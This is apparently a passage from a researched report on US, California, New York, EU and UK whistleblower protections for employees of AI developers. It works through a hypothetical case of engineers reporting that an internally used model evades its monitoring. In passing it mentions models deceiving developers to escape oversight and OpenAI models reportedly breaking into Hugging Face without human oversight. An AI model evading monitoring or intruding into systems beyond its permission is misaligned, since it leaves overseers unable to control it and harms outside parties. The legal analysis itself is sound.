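The employee's report has to concern securities law. If the company told investors that it monitors every internal model, the failed test suggests that it misled them, and the employee could report this to the SEC. If the company never mentioned monitoring to investors, the rule probably doesn't help the employee. The SEC can fine the company and ask a court to order changes in its future behaviour, but it can't reverse a dismissal.

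A different federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. If A suspects that using the model is illegal, A could explain to a federal or state investigator exactly how the model evades monitoring. The immunity wouldn't cover the same explanation given to METR or a newspaper.

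California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, limits the agreements that people sign when they leave a job. A non-disparagement clause can't prevent a former employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. The agreement must state this exception. The Act covers more than reports to the government, so it may protect someone who talks to a journalist.

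All of these protections depend on unlawful conduct, but many dangers at AI developers may be legal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider it highly uncertain whether a company would break the law by adding only weak safeguards to a model capable of devastating cyberattacks and publicly misrepresenting its test results. A's position is even weaker because A's company has released nothing and may have made no false statement.

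The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would partly fill this gap. It would protect warnings of a substantial and specific danger and prevent companies from removing that protection by contract. But it would cover only reports to the government or inside the company. Bullock and Arnold think this limit is sensible, because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. Someone who warned the public about a danger that broke no law would still depend on a judge refusing to enforce the NDA. SB 53 already protects some reports of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't give employees a general right to publish confidential information either.

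### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024, two months after OpenAI promised to drop the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's employment contracts, severance contracts and NDAs. According to The Decoder, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI required employees to give up any award the SEC might pay them for information, and to get permission before reporting problems to the authorities. If the allegations are true, both terms are hard to reconcile with Rule 21F-17.

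The whistleblowers also sent the SEC's commissioners a letter, dated 1 July, asking them to "immediately approve an investigation into OpenAI's prior NDAs", according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They wanted the SEC to obtain all the relevant agreements, penalise the company and make sure employees knew their rights. A law firm's press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), states as fact that the contracts were illegal, but no court or regulator is known to have ruled on them.

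Senator Grassley, whose office had received the whistleblowers' letter, said OpenAI's agreements "must change", according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. He wrote to OpenAI to ask how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 and how each had ended.

The SEC does not appear to have announced any decision. It can investigate a company and close the case without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean that it rejected the complaint. More than two years later, employees who signed those contracts have no public ruling on whether the terms were lawful.

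### How damages can mount

Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams shows how expensive a non-disparagement clause can become, although it isn't about AI safety. Wynn-Williams was a director of public policy at the company, then called Facebook, until it dismissed her in August 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement in which she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff, its products or her time there.

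In *Complaint*, the lawsuit she later filed against Meta, Wynn-Williams (2026) says she had no real choice but to sign the agreement. She says she was still ill after a dangerous childbirth and needed to sign to keep her health coverage and to claim back more than $300,000 in business expenses, which she says Meta never paid. Meta argues that she agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026).

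In March 2025 Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir accusing Meta's executives of misconduct. Meta immediately went to arbitration. The emergency arbitrator found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without a quick order, and told her to stop disparaging the company and promoting the book (Insurance Journal, *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee*, 2025). She did not attend the hearing, and says Meta had sent the notice to an email address she hadn't used in years.

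The arbitrator had no power over the publisher, which had not signed the severance agreement, so the book stayed on sale. He did not decide whether the book was true. Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book* reports that Meta's spokesman called it "false and defamatory", although Meta had promised in the same agreement not to issue disparaging statements about Wynn-Williams.

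Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the clause, plus other damages and any book earnings resulting from breaches, according to PPC Land. In March 2026 it asked the arbitrator for another $1,500 per violation. The total is not publicly known, but 16 breaches at $50,000 each would cost her more than the $780,000 she reportedly received. A company might try to count every interview or critical remark as a separate breach.

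If A signed a similar clause in return for $87,500, two breaches would cost more than the payment. B's savings wouldn't cover two breaches either. Someone who has signed only an ordinary NDA may face a smaller or less predictable claim, because the NDA sets no fixed sum and the company generally has to prove how much the disclosure harmed it.

The order has also restricted what Wynn-Williams can do in public. In May 2026 she sat silently through an hour-long panel at the Hay literary festival because Meta had cited her planned appearance when it asked for sanctions. Meta denied silencing her and said it was entitled to ask her to obey the order, according to Mediaite's *‘Hostage Situation’*. She says Meta interprets the order as covering even private conversations with her family, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court*.

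The dispute also shows the difference between speaking to the public and speaking to the government. Wynn-Williams testified on Capitol Hill in April 2025, less than a month after the order (photograph in Ortutay, 2026). In June 2026 she asked a federal court to cancel the order. The judge heard arguments in August but does not appear to have ruled. Even if she wins, the order will have limited what she could say in public for well over a year.

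### Whether unenforceable agreements keep people quiet

GAO found that broad NDAs discourage reports even when unenforceable. It based this on interviews with specialists at six organisations that work on disclosures, so the finding is informed opinion rather than a measurement. Federal Trade Commission officials had more direct experience of some people refusing to cooperate with them, or limiting what they said, because of an NDA.

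From 2019, three US states prohibited companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022; final version 2026), Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied how workers' Glassdoor reviews of their employers changed afterwards. Average ratings fell by about 5%, enough to take a company from 3.5 stars to about 3.3. Workers wrote more negative reviews, fewer reviewers hid their identity, and work-related complaints to federal agencies rose.

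The laws seem to have affected the press as well. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that newspapers published more about the affected companies, especially about legal issues and social responsibility, and that the articles became more negative. The increase was concentrated among companies that had many employees or already received a lot of media attention. Investors also reacted more strongly to these articles, which suggests that employees were revealing new information.

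These results fit the idea that NDAs silence people even when courts wouldn't enforce them, since contracts that hid illegal conduct were often hard to enforce even before the new laws. But the results don't prove it, because the laws both made it clearer that such terms were invalid and, as Sockin and colleagues acknowledge, strengthened protection against retaliation. Either change could have made people more willing to speak. Posting a Glassdoor review is also far less risky than making a safety report would be for A, and the laws covered only unlawful conduct. Telling A that the NDA is partly invalid might therefore have less effect than the studies suggest.

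### Why companies insist on secrecy

AI developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training, and may be able to remove its safeguards. A hostile state or a criminal group could then use a model the company had judged too dangerous to release. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report security flaws that could allow such a theft.

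Even a short description of a new training method might save a competitor months of experiments, and no one can undo the leak. Companies also use NDAs to protect their reputations, as GAO notes, but that is a much weaker reason to hide a danger from the public.

The case for secrecy is strong for weights and training methods, but weak for the bare fact that a monitoring test failed, because knowing this wouldn't help anyone build a model. NDAs rarely make this distinction, so an employee who reveals only the failed test may still be in breach.

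### Five ways to disclose the same concern

Suppose A wants to tell someone that the company is using a model whose monitoring fails. The table ranks five possible recipients by the risk that the company could successfully sue A, assuming A has signed an NDA but no non-disparagement clause.

| Recipient | Does the NDA forbid it? | What could protect A | Risk of a successful lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
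| A manager | No, if the manager may see the results | A doesn't need legal protection from a lawsuit | Very low |
| A's own lawyer | Possibly, if it makes no exception for legal advice | The lawyer's duty of secrecy, and trade-secret immunity if A suspects a violation | Low |
| A regulator | It can't forbid reports of unlawful conduct | Trade-secret immunity, Rule 21F-17 and whistleblower laws | Low if the company may have broken a law, otherwise uncertain |
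| An outside safety group | Yes, without the company's permission | Written permission | High |
| A journalist | Yes | Very little, unless the conduct is unlawful | Highest |

This ranking covers only lawsuits. A manager is the safest person to tell in that respect, but can also dismiss A the same afternoon.

Telling a safety group is less risky than telling a journalist, mainly because the group can keep the details private. Publication destroys a trade secret, so the company can claim much larger damages. But the group's good intentions don't make the disclosure lawful, and a court may see little difference between the two if A hands over the full test records without permission. Korbak's job at OpenAI was to talk to METR, and he still ended up in a dispute over how he did it. Written permission that states what A may share would remove most of this risk.

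The risk of being sued also depends on how much A discloses. A could tell a regulator that the test failed, when it took place and where the company keeps the results, without describing how the model evades monitoring. If the regulator needs the method, A can supply it later with a lawyer's help. A could also comment to a journalist on information that is already public, which an NDA doesn't forbid.

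A should normally see the lawyer before going to anyone outside the company. A's protection when reporting to a regulator depends on whether A can reasonably suspect a violation of law, and an engineer may not know which laws apply. For example, A could report a danger that is not itself illegal to the SEC if the company misled investors about it. Two hours of advice at $500 an hour would cost $1,000, which even B could afford.

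## United States laws against retaliation

The United States has no general statute for private-sector whistleblowers. As LawAI explains, Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing and particular industries, including railways and food production. Federal law protects a railway worker who reports a hazardous condition, but Congress has not passed an equivalent law for AI engineers. Before Employee A tells anyone outside the company, A's lawyer therefore has to work out which law, if any, would make a dismissal unlawful.

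A lawyer would check four things under each law: whether it covers the employee, whether it protects this kind of information, whether it allows a report to this recipient, and what a court could order afterwards. Even an accurate report about a real danger is unprotected if it fails any of the first three tests, for example because the employee sent it to the wrong office.

### Laws about fraud and investors

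Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron. Its whistleblower section covers employees of companies with publicly traded securities, so it applies to US staff at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It generally does not apply to staff at OpenAI or at the private company where A and B work.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report shareholder fraud, certain other frauds, or breaches of SEC rules. An engineer at a listed developer who reports a failed monitoring test would have to connect the failure to one of these, most likely through something the company told investors. The engineer can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate. An employee who wins can get the job back, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal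 fees. The company can't force the claim into arbitration.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and also applies to private companies, but it protects only employees who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, lost his job after reporting suspected breaches of securities law to senior managers but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act therefore did not protect him.

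An employee who is fired after reporting only to the board has no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank. If the employee wrote to the SEC before being fired, the Act can protect them even if the company knew only about the report to the board. The employee must still have reasonably believed that the company broke securities law.

### Companies with government contracts

Two less familiar statutes may help A and B more. 41 U.S.C. 4712 covers employees of most federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients, and 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers employees of companies working for the Defense Department or NASA. Both protect reports of waste and lawbreaking connected with a contract. They also protect reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger doesn't involve a violation of law.

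Sayidali and colleagues argue that federal protections for private-sector workers mostly don't cover warnings about AI safety, but they don't discuss these two statutes. The omission matters because several AI developers have done government work. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A company could still dispute whether the statutes apply. OpenAI made its agreement through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, which may not employ the researcher who found the problem. It was also a prototype agreement, which is legally different from an ordinary purchasing contract. The company might also argue that the danger must be connected to its government work. The statutes' wording doesn't include this condition, but a court might be reluctant to protect every safety report at a large company because of one small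 contract. Both statutes also exclude some intelligence work.

An employee can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the official who oversees the contract, or a law enforcement agency. Inside the company, the recipient must be a manager or other employee whose job includes investigating or dealing with misconduct. An outside director may not qualify, so an employee who reports to one is safer also sending the report to the general counsel.

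If the inspector general's investigation supports the complaint, the agency can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay compensation, including back pay and legal fees. An employee who gets no relief from the agency can go to court. Employees can't waive these rights by contract.

The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Gary Peters and Chuck Grassley, would make clear that the protection also applies when a federal official orders the reprisal. A committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in December 2025. The change could matter at an AI developer if, for example, an official who wanted to keep using a model asked the company to remove an engineer who was criticising it.

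### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

Since 1978, US law has protected federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger." A leading case on the phrase's meaning concerned Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police. In 2003 she told The Washington Post that her force was short of officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway it patrolled. The government dismissed her the following year.

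In 2008 the appeals court in Chambers's case explained how to judge whether a danger is substantial and specific. A danger is more specific if the harm is likely and may happen soon, and less specific if the harm would occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions" or in the distant future. How substantial the danger is depends on how bad the consequences could be. Chambers got her job back in 2011, more than six years after losing it.

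A's report would be strong on two of these points. The company is already using the model, so an accident could happen at any time, and the consequences could be very serious. The report is weakest on likelihood, because a judge might call an accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance improbable.

An employee could strengthen the report by describing what has already happened. "The monitoring missed 40 of 100 attempts to disable a security control" describes a present fault that the recipient can check, while "This model might escape and kill thousands of people" depends on many more guesses. Bullock and Arnold point out that a law based on this test will probably not protect someone who reports highly speculative future harms.

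### California, New York and Illinois

California Labor Code 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken a federal, state or local law or regulation. They can report this to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

California law can protect an employee who reports that an AI developer's monitoring fails, even if people at the company already know. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that a report can qualify for protection even if the recipient already has the information. In that case, a nightclub worker had complained to the club's owner about unpaid wages, which the owner presumably knew about.

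Employees who win can recover their losses and legal fees, and the employer may have to pay a penalty of up to $10,000. The penalty is hardly a deterrent, since a company with $500 million of annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater risk to the company, especially if the employee has lost millions of dollars in equity.

Section 1102.5 has two large gaps for workers at AI developers. It doesn't protect independent contractors or people who report a danger that breaks no law. An employee has to point to a rule the company might have broken, which can be hard with a new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service that started in 1999. Courts took until 2005 to settle when such services were illegal.

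New York Labor Law 740 fills both gaps. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects people who tell a supervisor or a public body about employer conduct that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before going to a public body, they normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, but there are exceptions, such as when they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and won't fix the problem. A might qualify for this exception.

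Under section 740 of the New York Labor Law, a court can order reinstatement or future pay instead, along with lost wages, legal fees and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages. New York's new AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, but it gives large AI developers legal duties, so an employee who reports a breach of those duties can rely on section 740.

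Illinois's general whistleblower law covers substantial and specific dangers as well as lawbreaking, as LawAI notes, and requires only a good-faith belief. AI staff in Illinois therefore don't depend on the state's separate AI measure, SB 315, for this protection. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that protect only reports of lawbreaking, but Illinois is also an exception. A and B work in California, so neither state's law helps them. A company's staff can have quite different rights depending on which office they work in.

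### Which employees and dangers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly closed the gap for dangers that break no law. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or have started training one on that scale. Some duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

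In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. That list is probably out of date, because developers have since released many larger models.

The new protection applies to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a dangerous loss of control, certain thefts of model weights, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. LawAI points out that the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only a small team that studies catastrophic risks, so a court may have to decide who is covered.

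A, who helped build the monitoring, almost certainly qualifies, but B, who prepares data for a different model, probably doesn't. SB 53 also leaves out independent contractors and the staff of outside evaluators. An early draft included contractors, but according to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments removed them and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law's safety duties from $10 million to $1 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The word "illusion" fits B's situation fairly well, though it seems too strong for someone like A.

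A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share value doesn't count as damage.

The harm also has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

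- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. A model that could kill hundreds of people in separate accidents might not qualify, because no single incident would be large enough. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't qualify under the second item, however much damage it does. LawAI's earlier article describes another case, a model that helps terrorists with conventional explosives. The article was discussing a draft with a threshold of 100 people, but the final law still doesn't cover that case.

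An employee who had foreseen in June 2026 that OpenAI's models might break into Hugging Face would have met one condition for protection, because the models acted without meaningful human oversight. But the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to fear more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 serious injuries. Under New York's test, a smaller but concrete danger to public safety could have been enough.

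The possible accident in A's case is large enough to qualify, and SB 53 covers a company's use of its own models, even unreleased ones. It is less clear whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is "material", because the law gives no minimum probability. A would also need a believable account of how the unmonitored model could evade control or commit one of the listed crimes.

### How a lawful danger can become a violation

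An employee may find it easier to show that a developer broke its own safety framework than to prove a catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight.

If the company's framework promises that every internal model will have working monitoring, the failed test is evidence that the company is breaking the law. A can then report a violation without showing that 50 people might die. So can B, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53. If the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", both employees have a much weaker case. Both should read the published framework before writing anything.

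Other breaches of SB 53 could help whistleblowers in the same way. A developer may not make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. It must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

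If the model deceived the company during ordinary internal use and got around the monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, the company would have to report this. It wouldn't have to if the model did so only in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A therefore needs to know how the company discovered the failure as well as what the model did.

### Recipients, notices and remedies under SB 53

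Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services isn't on this list, though it receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee who sent it a warning about a danger that broke no law might have no protection under this section of the law. SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", which leaves some doubt about whether one member of Congress would count.

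Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. An employee could use this channel to reach the board anonymously, but might have to wait almost three months for the next quarterly update.

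An employee can use the channel to report a concern in good faith, but has a retaliation claim under SB 53 only if they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported, which is a higher standard. As LawAI explains, an employee could properly report a sincere but poorly supported fear, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

Developers have to tell covered employees about these rights. They can post a notice in every workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send employees a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. If the company sends written notices only to covered employees and B receives one, it could be useful evidence that B was covered.

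SB 53 also makes it unlawful to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports, even if the company never enforces the contract. The employee can ask a court to order the company to stop.

The rules on proof favour employees. A would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed A anyway, for an independent and legitimate reason. Winning employees can recover legal fees and use the remedies available under other California laws. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* mentions penalties of up to $1 million alongside employees' right to sue, but that maximum applies to breaches of the safety and reporting duties. The maximum penalty for retaliation is still $10,000.

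A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal might frighten other employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the order put A back on the payroll with the usual vesting, A would keep earning $250,000 in shares each quarter. B can seek a similar order after reporting a violation under section 1102.5, and reinstatement within 60 days might save B's visa. Neither can count on a judge acting that quickly. The company can still dismiss an employee for unrelated misconduct.

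Even a protected report may not lead to any action. LawAI points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken a law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports it has reviewed. The annual reports may give employees their first evidence of how many people use the law.

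### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Grassley's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would extend protection to AI workers nationwide who report dangers that break no law. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of the model's size or the company's revenue. This would avoid uncertainty about whether a particular worker's job is covered.

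The bill protects reports of a breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the report is true, and the danger needn't threaten any particular number of people.

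The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could cause trouble for an employee who reports a newly discovered danger before the company has had a chance to fix it. The risk is smaller for A and B, because people at their company know that the monitoring fails and are using the model anyway.

An employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to act. Remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. An employer couldn't use a contract to remove these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

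Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1792* (2025), on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups urging the chairman of the health and labour committee to support the bill.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the original bill on its own by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI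 Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Neither version had become law by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still arguing over additions to the final defence bill. If Congress leaves the whistleblower terms out, the separate bill will expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January, and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. That looks achievable for a bill with Republican sponsors, but A shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether to report this month.

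A third proposal appeared in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covers audits, safety frameworks and incident reports, and includes its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues think it shares some strengths of Grassley's bill, such as the reasonable-belief standard, but only "to an extent".

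### Gaps in the federal proposals

Sayidali and colleagues support these proposals but identify three gaps. One is that a company could still ask employees to sign an unlawfully broad confidentiality agreement without penalty. A rule for AI similar to the SEC's Rule 21F-17 would help people who are still deciding whether to report.

The proposals also leave out unpaid testers. Grassley's bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. An academic who tests a model for free has no salary to lose, but the company can cancel their account or sue them. Companies need to cut off people who abuse their systems, but a narrow rule could forbid them to withdraw someone's access for reporting a danger to the government.

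The proposals also don't mention lost equity. Suppose A wins a case two years after being dismissed and has earned nothing in the meantime. Lost salary would come to $700,000, or $1.4 million when doubled. Over those two years, A would have earned another $2 million in shares. If a court treated the shares as back pay, they would add $4 million to the award after doubling, assuming their value hadn't changed. If the court thought the value of private shares was too speculative, it might add nothing.

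Grassley's bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could cover a company that cancels vested shares after an employee leaves. It also allows "any other appropriate remedy". A judge could reasonably use these words to compensate A for the equity, but A might wait years to find out. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that names equity clawbacks as retaliation. I'd also name the loss of unvested shares and exclusion from tender offers, since companies are much more likely to use those against a dismissed employee.

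### The objection about trade secrets

The usual objection to broad whistleblower protection is that it could make trade secrets worthless. In LawAI's example, a company hires a competitor's engineer, obtains the method behind a new model and claims that the engineer made a protected disclosure. Developers would then have less reason to fund research.

This is a good argument against protecting every disclosure regardless of who receives it, but a weak one against Grassley's bill, which doesn't protect disclosures to competitors, journalists or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025 that they had seen little industry opposition to the bill. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, according to the state Assembly's analysis.

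Government offices can also leak the reports they receive. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other agencies. LawAI suggests that a federal law should name an office with experience of handling sensitive AI information. This would probably help employees as much as companies, since few engineers know which government office has the expertise to understand a failed monitoring test.

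Federal trade-secret immunity covers confidential reports of a suspected violation of law, while the newer SB 53 also protects some reports of lawful dangers. If A gave the California Attorney General a secret monitoring method to explain a lawful danger, A might have to argue that a trade-secret lawsuit was unlawful retaliation. This risk is another reason to leave the method out of the first report.

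### Whether federal law could remove state protections

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Some of the 2026 proposals might have removed SB 53's whistleblower section without replacing it with anything equally strong.

The draft Great American AI Act would have imposed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Section 1102.5 would probably have survived, because it applies to every employer in California. SB 53's whistleblower section was at greater risk because it applies only to AI developers, though California could have argued that the section regulates employment rather than model development.

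Pre-emption could also weaken section 1102.5 indirectly. If Congress cancelled the state duty to follow a published safety framework, breaking a promise in the framework would no longer be a violation that A or B could report. A new federal duty could restore the protection, because section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law. Employees would be worse off if the federal duty were weaker or if Congress created none.

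State laws were still under threat in September, when senators were discussing a plan to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). By December the main House proposals had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would pre-empt stronger state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a report that the revised FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws.

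In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order can't repeal SB 53, but a successful lawsuit could stop California from enforcing it. For now, A can use the law.

### A's and B's reports under each law

In the table, A and B work in California for a private company that counts as a large frontier developer and has a federal contract. A reports to the board and then to a suitable government agency. B tells only a senior manager who has authority over B and whose job includes investigating safety problems. "Law broken" means the company has breached its published safety framework.

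| Law | A, law broken | A, no law broken | B, law broken | B, no law broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, the company is private | No | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if the company also broke securities law and A told the SEC first | No | No | No |
| Federal contractor statutes | Probably, as a report of danger | Probably | Probably, as a report of danger | Probably |
| California section 1102.5 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
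| SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Probably not | Probably not |
| New York section 740 or Illinois law, if they worked there | Yes | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Yes, as a report of danger | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, as a report of danger | Yes, on the same condition |

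If no law is broken, B's protection depends almost entirely on the federal contractor statutes. Without a government contract, no statute in the table that is currently in force would clearly protect B. A court might still find that dismissing B violated public policy, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer can find such rulings hard to predict. A separate federal law on collective action may help if A and B raise the problem together.

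A's protection also depends on which agency receives the report. The contractor statutes list the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract as a recipient, and that inspector general should also count as a federal authority under SB 53 and a government agency under section 1102.5. None of the laws in the table protects a report that A makes only to METR or a journalist.

B has to be careful even when reporting inside the company. Handing the test results to A, as suggested earlier, would limit B's exposure, but it might not count as a protected report. A has no authority over B, so B would have to show that A's job included investigating or correcting the failure. Emailing the senior manager and copying A would be safer legally, but it would put B's name on the report.

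## Protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

An engineer in Paris or London could rely on a general whistleblower law that applies to almost every industry, whereas Employee A's protection in California depends on which law the company may have broken and which office receives the report. Neither the French nor the UK law deals specifically with AI, and both leave gaps for a report about an unreleased model.

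### The EU Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. Countries can also offer more protection. An employee who goes to court therefore relies mainly on national law.

The Directive covers far more people than California's SB 53. Current and former employees, contractors, shareholders, non-executive directors, volunteers, trainees and job applicants can all qualify. It also protects people who help a whistleblower, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer retaliation at work.

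The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields, which include product safety, public health and the security of computer networks. The breach can be one that has not happened yet but is very likely to, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of reporting and that the Directive covered it. Whistleblowers who make an honest mistake keep their protection, but member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

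Companies with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Member states are supposed to encourage employees to use this channel first when it could solve the problem and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. But employees can go straight to a public authority, which has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. A would not have to tell the same managers again before contacting an authority.

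The conditions for going public are stricter. Usually the employee must already have told an authority and received no appropriate response within the time limit. They can skip this step if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation, or that an authority would do little, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence. According to the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu, countries have implemented the option of public disclosure differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

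An employee who sues has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had justified grounds. This presumption would help employees most in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, where the company mentions misconduct but gives no details. The company could still keep those details from the public, but it would have to produce them in court. If it had good evidence of a serious and unrelated breach, the employee would probably lose.

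The Directive also gives whistleblowers immunity from lawsuits over confidentiality, trade secrets and defamation, provided they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. A could reveal that the monitoring failed and perhaps how, but would probably not need to hand over the model's weights. Employees are not liable for obtaining the information unless they committed a separate crime to get it, such as hacking. An employee can't sign these rights away, even in an arbitration clause.

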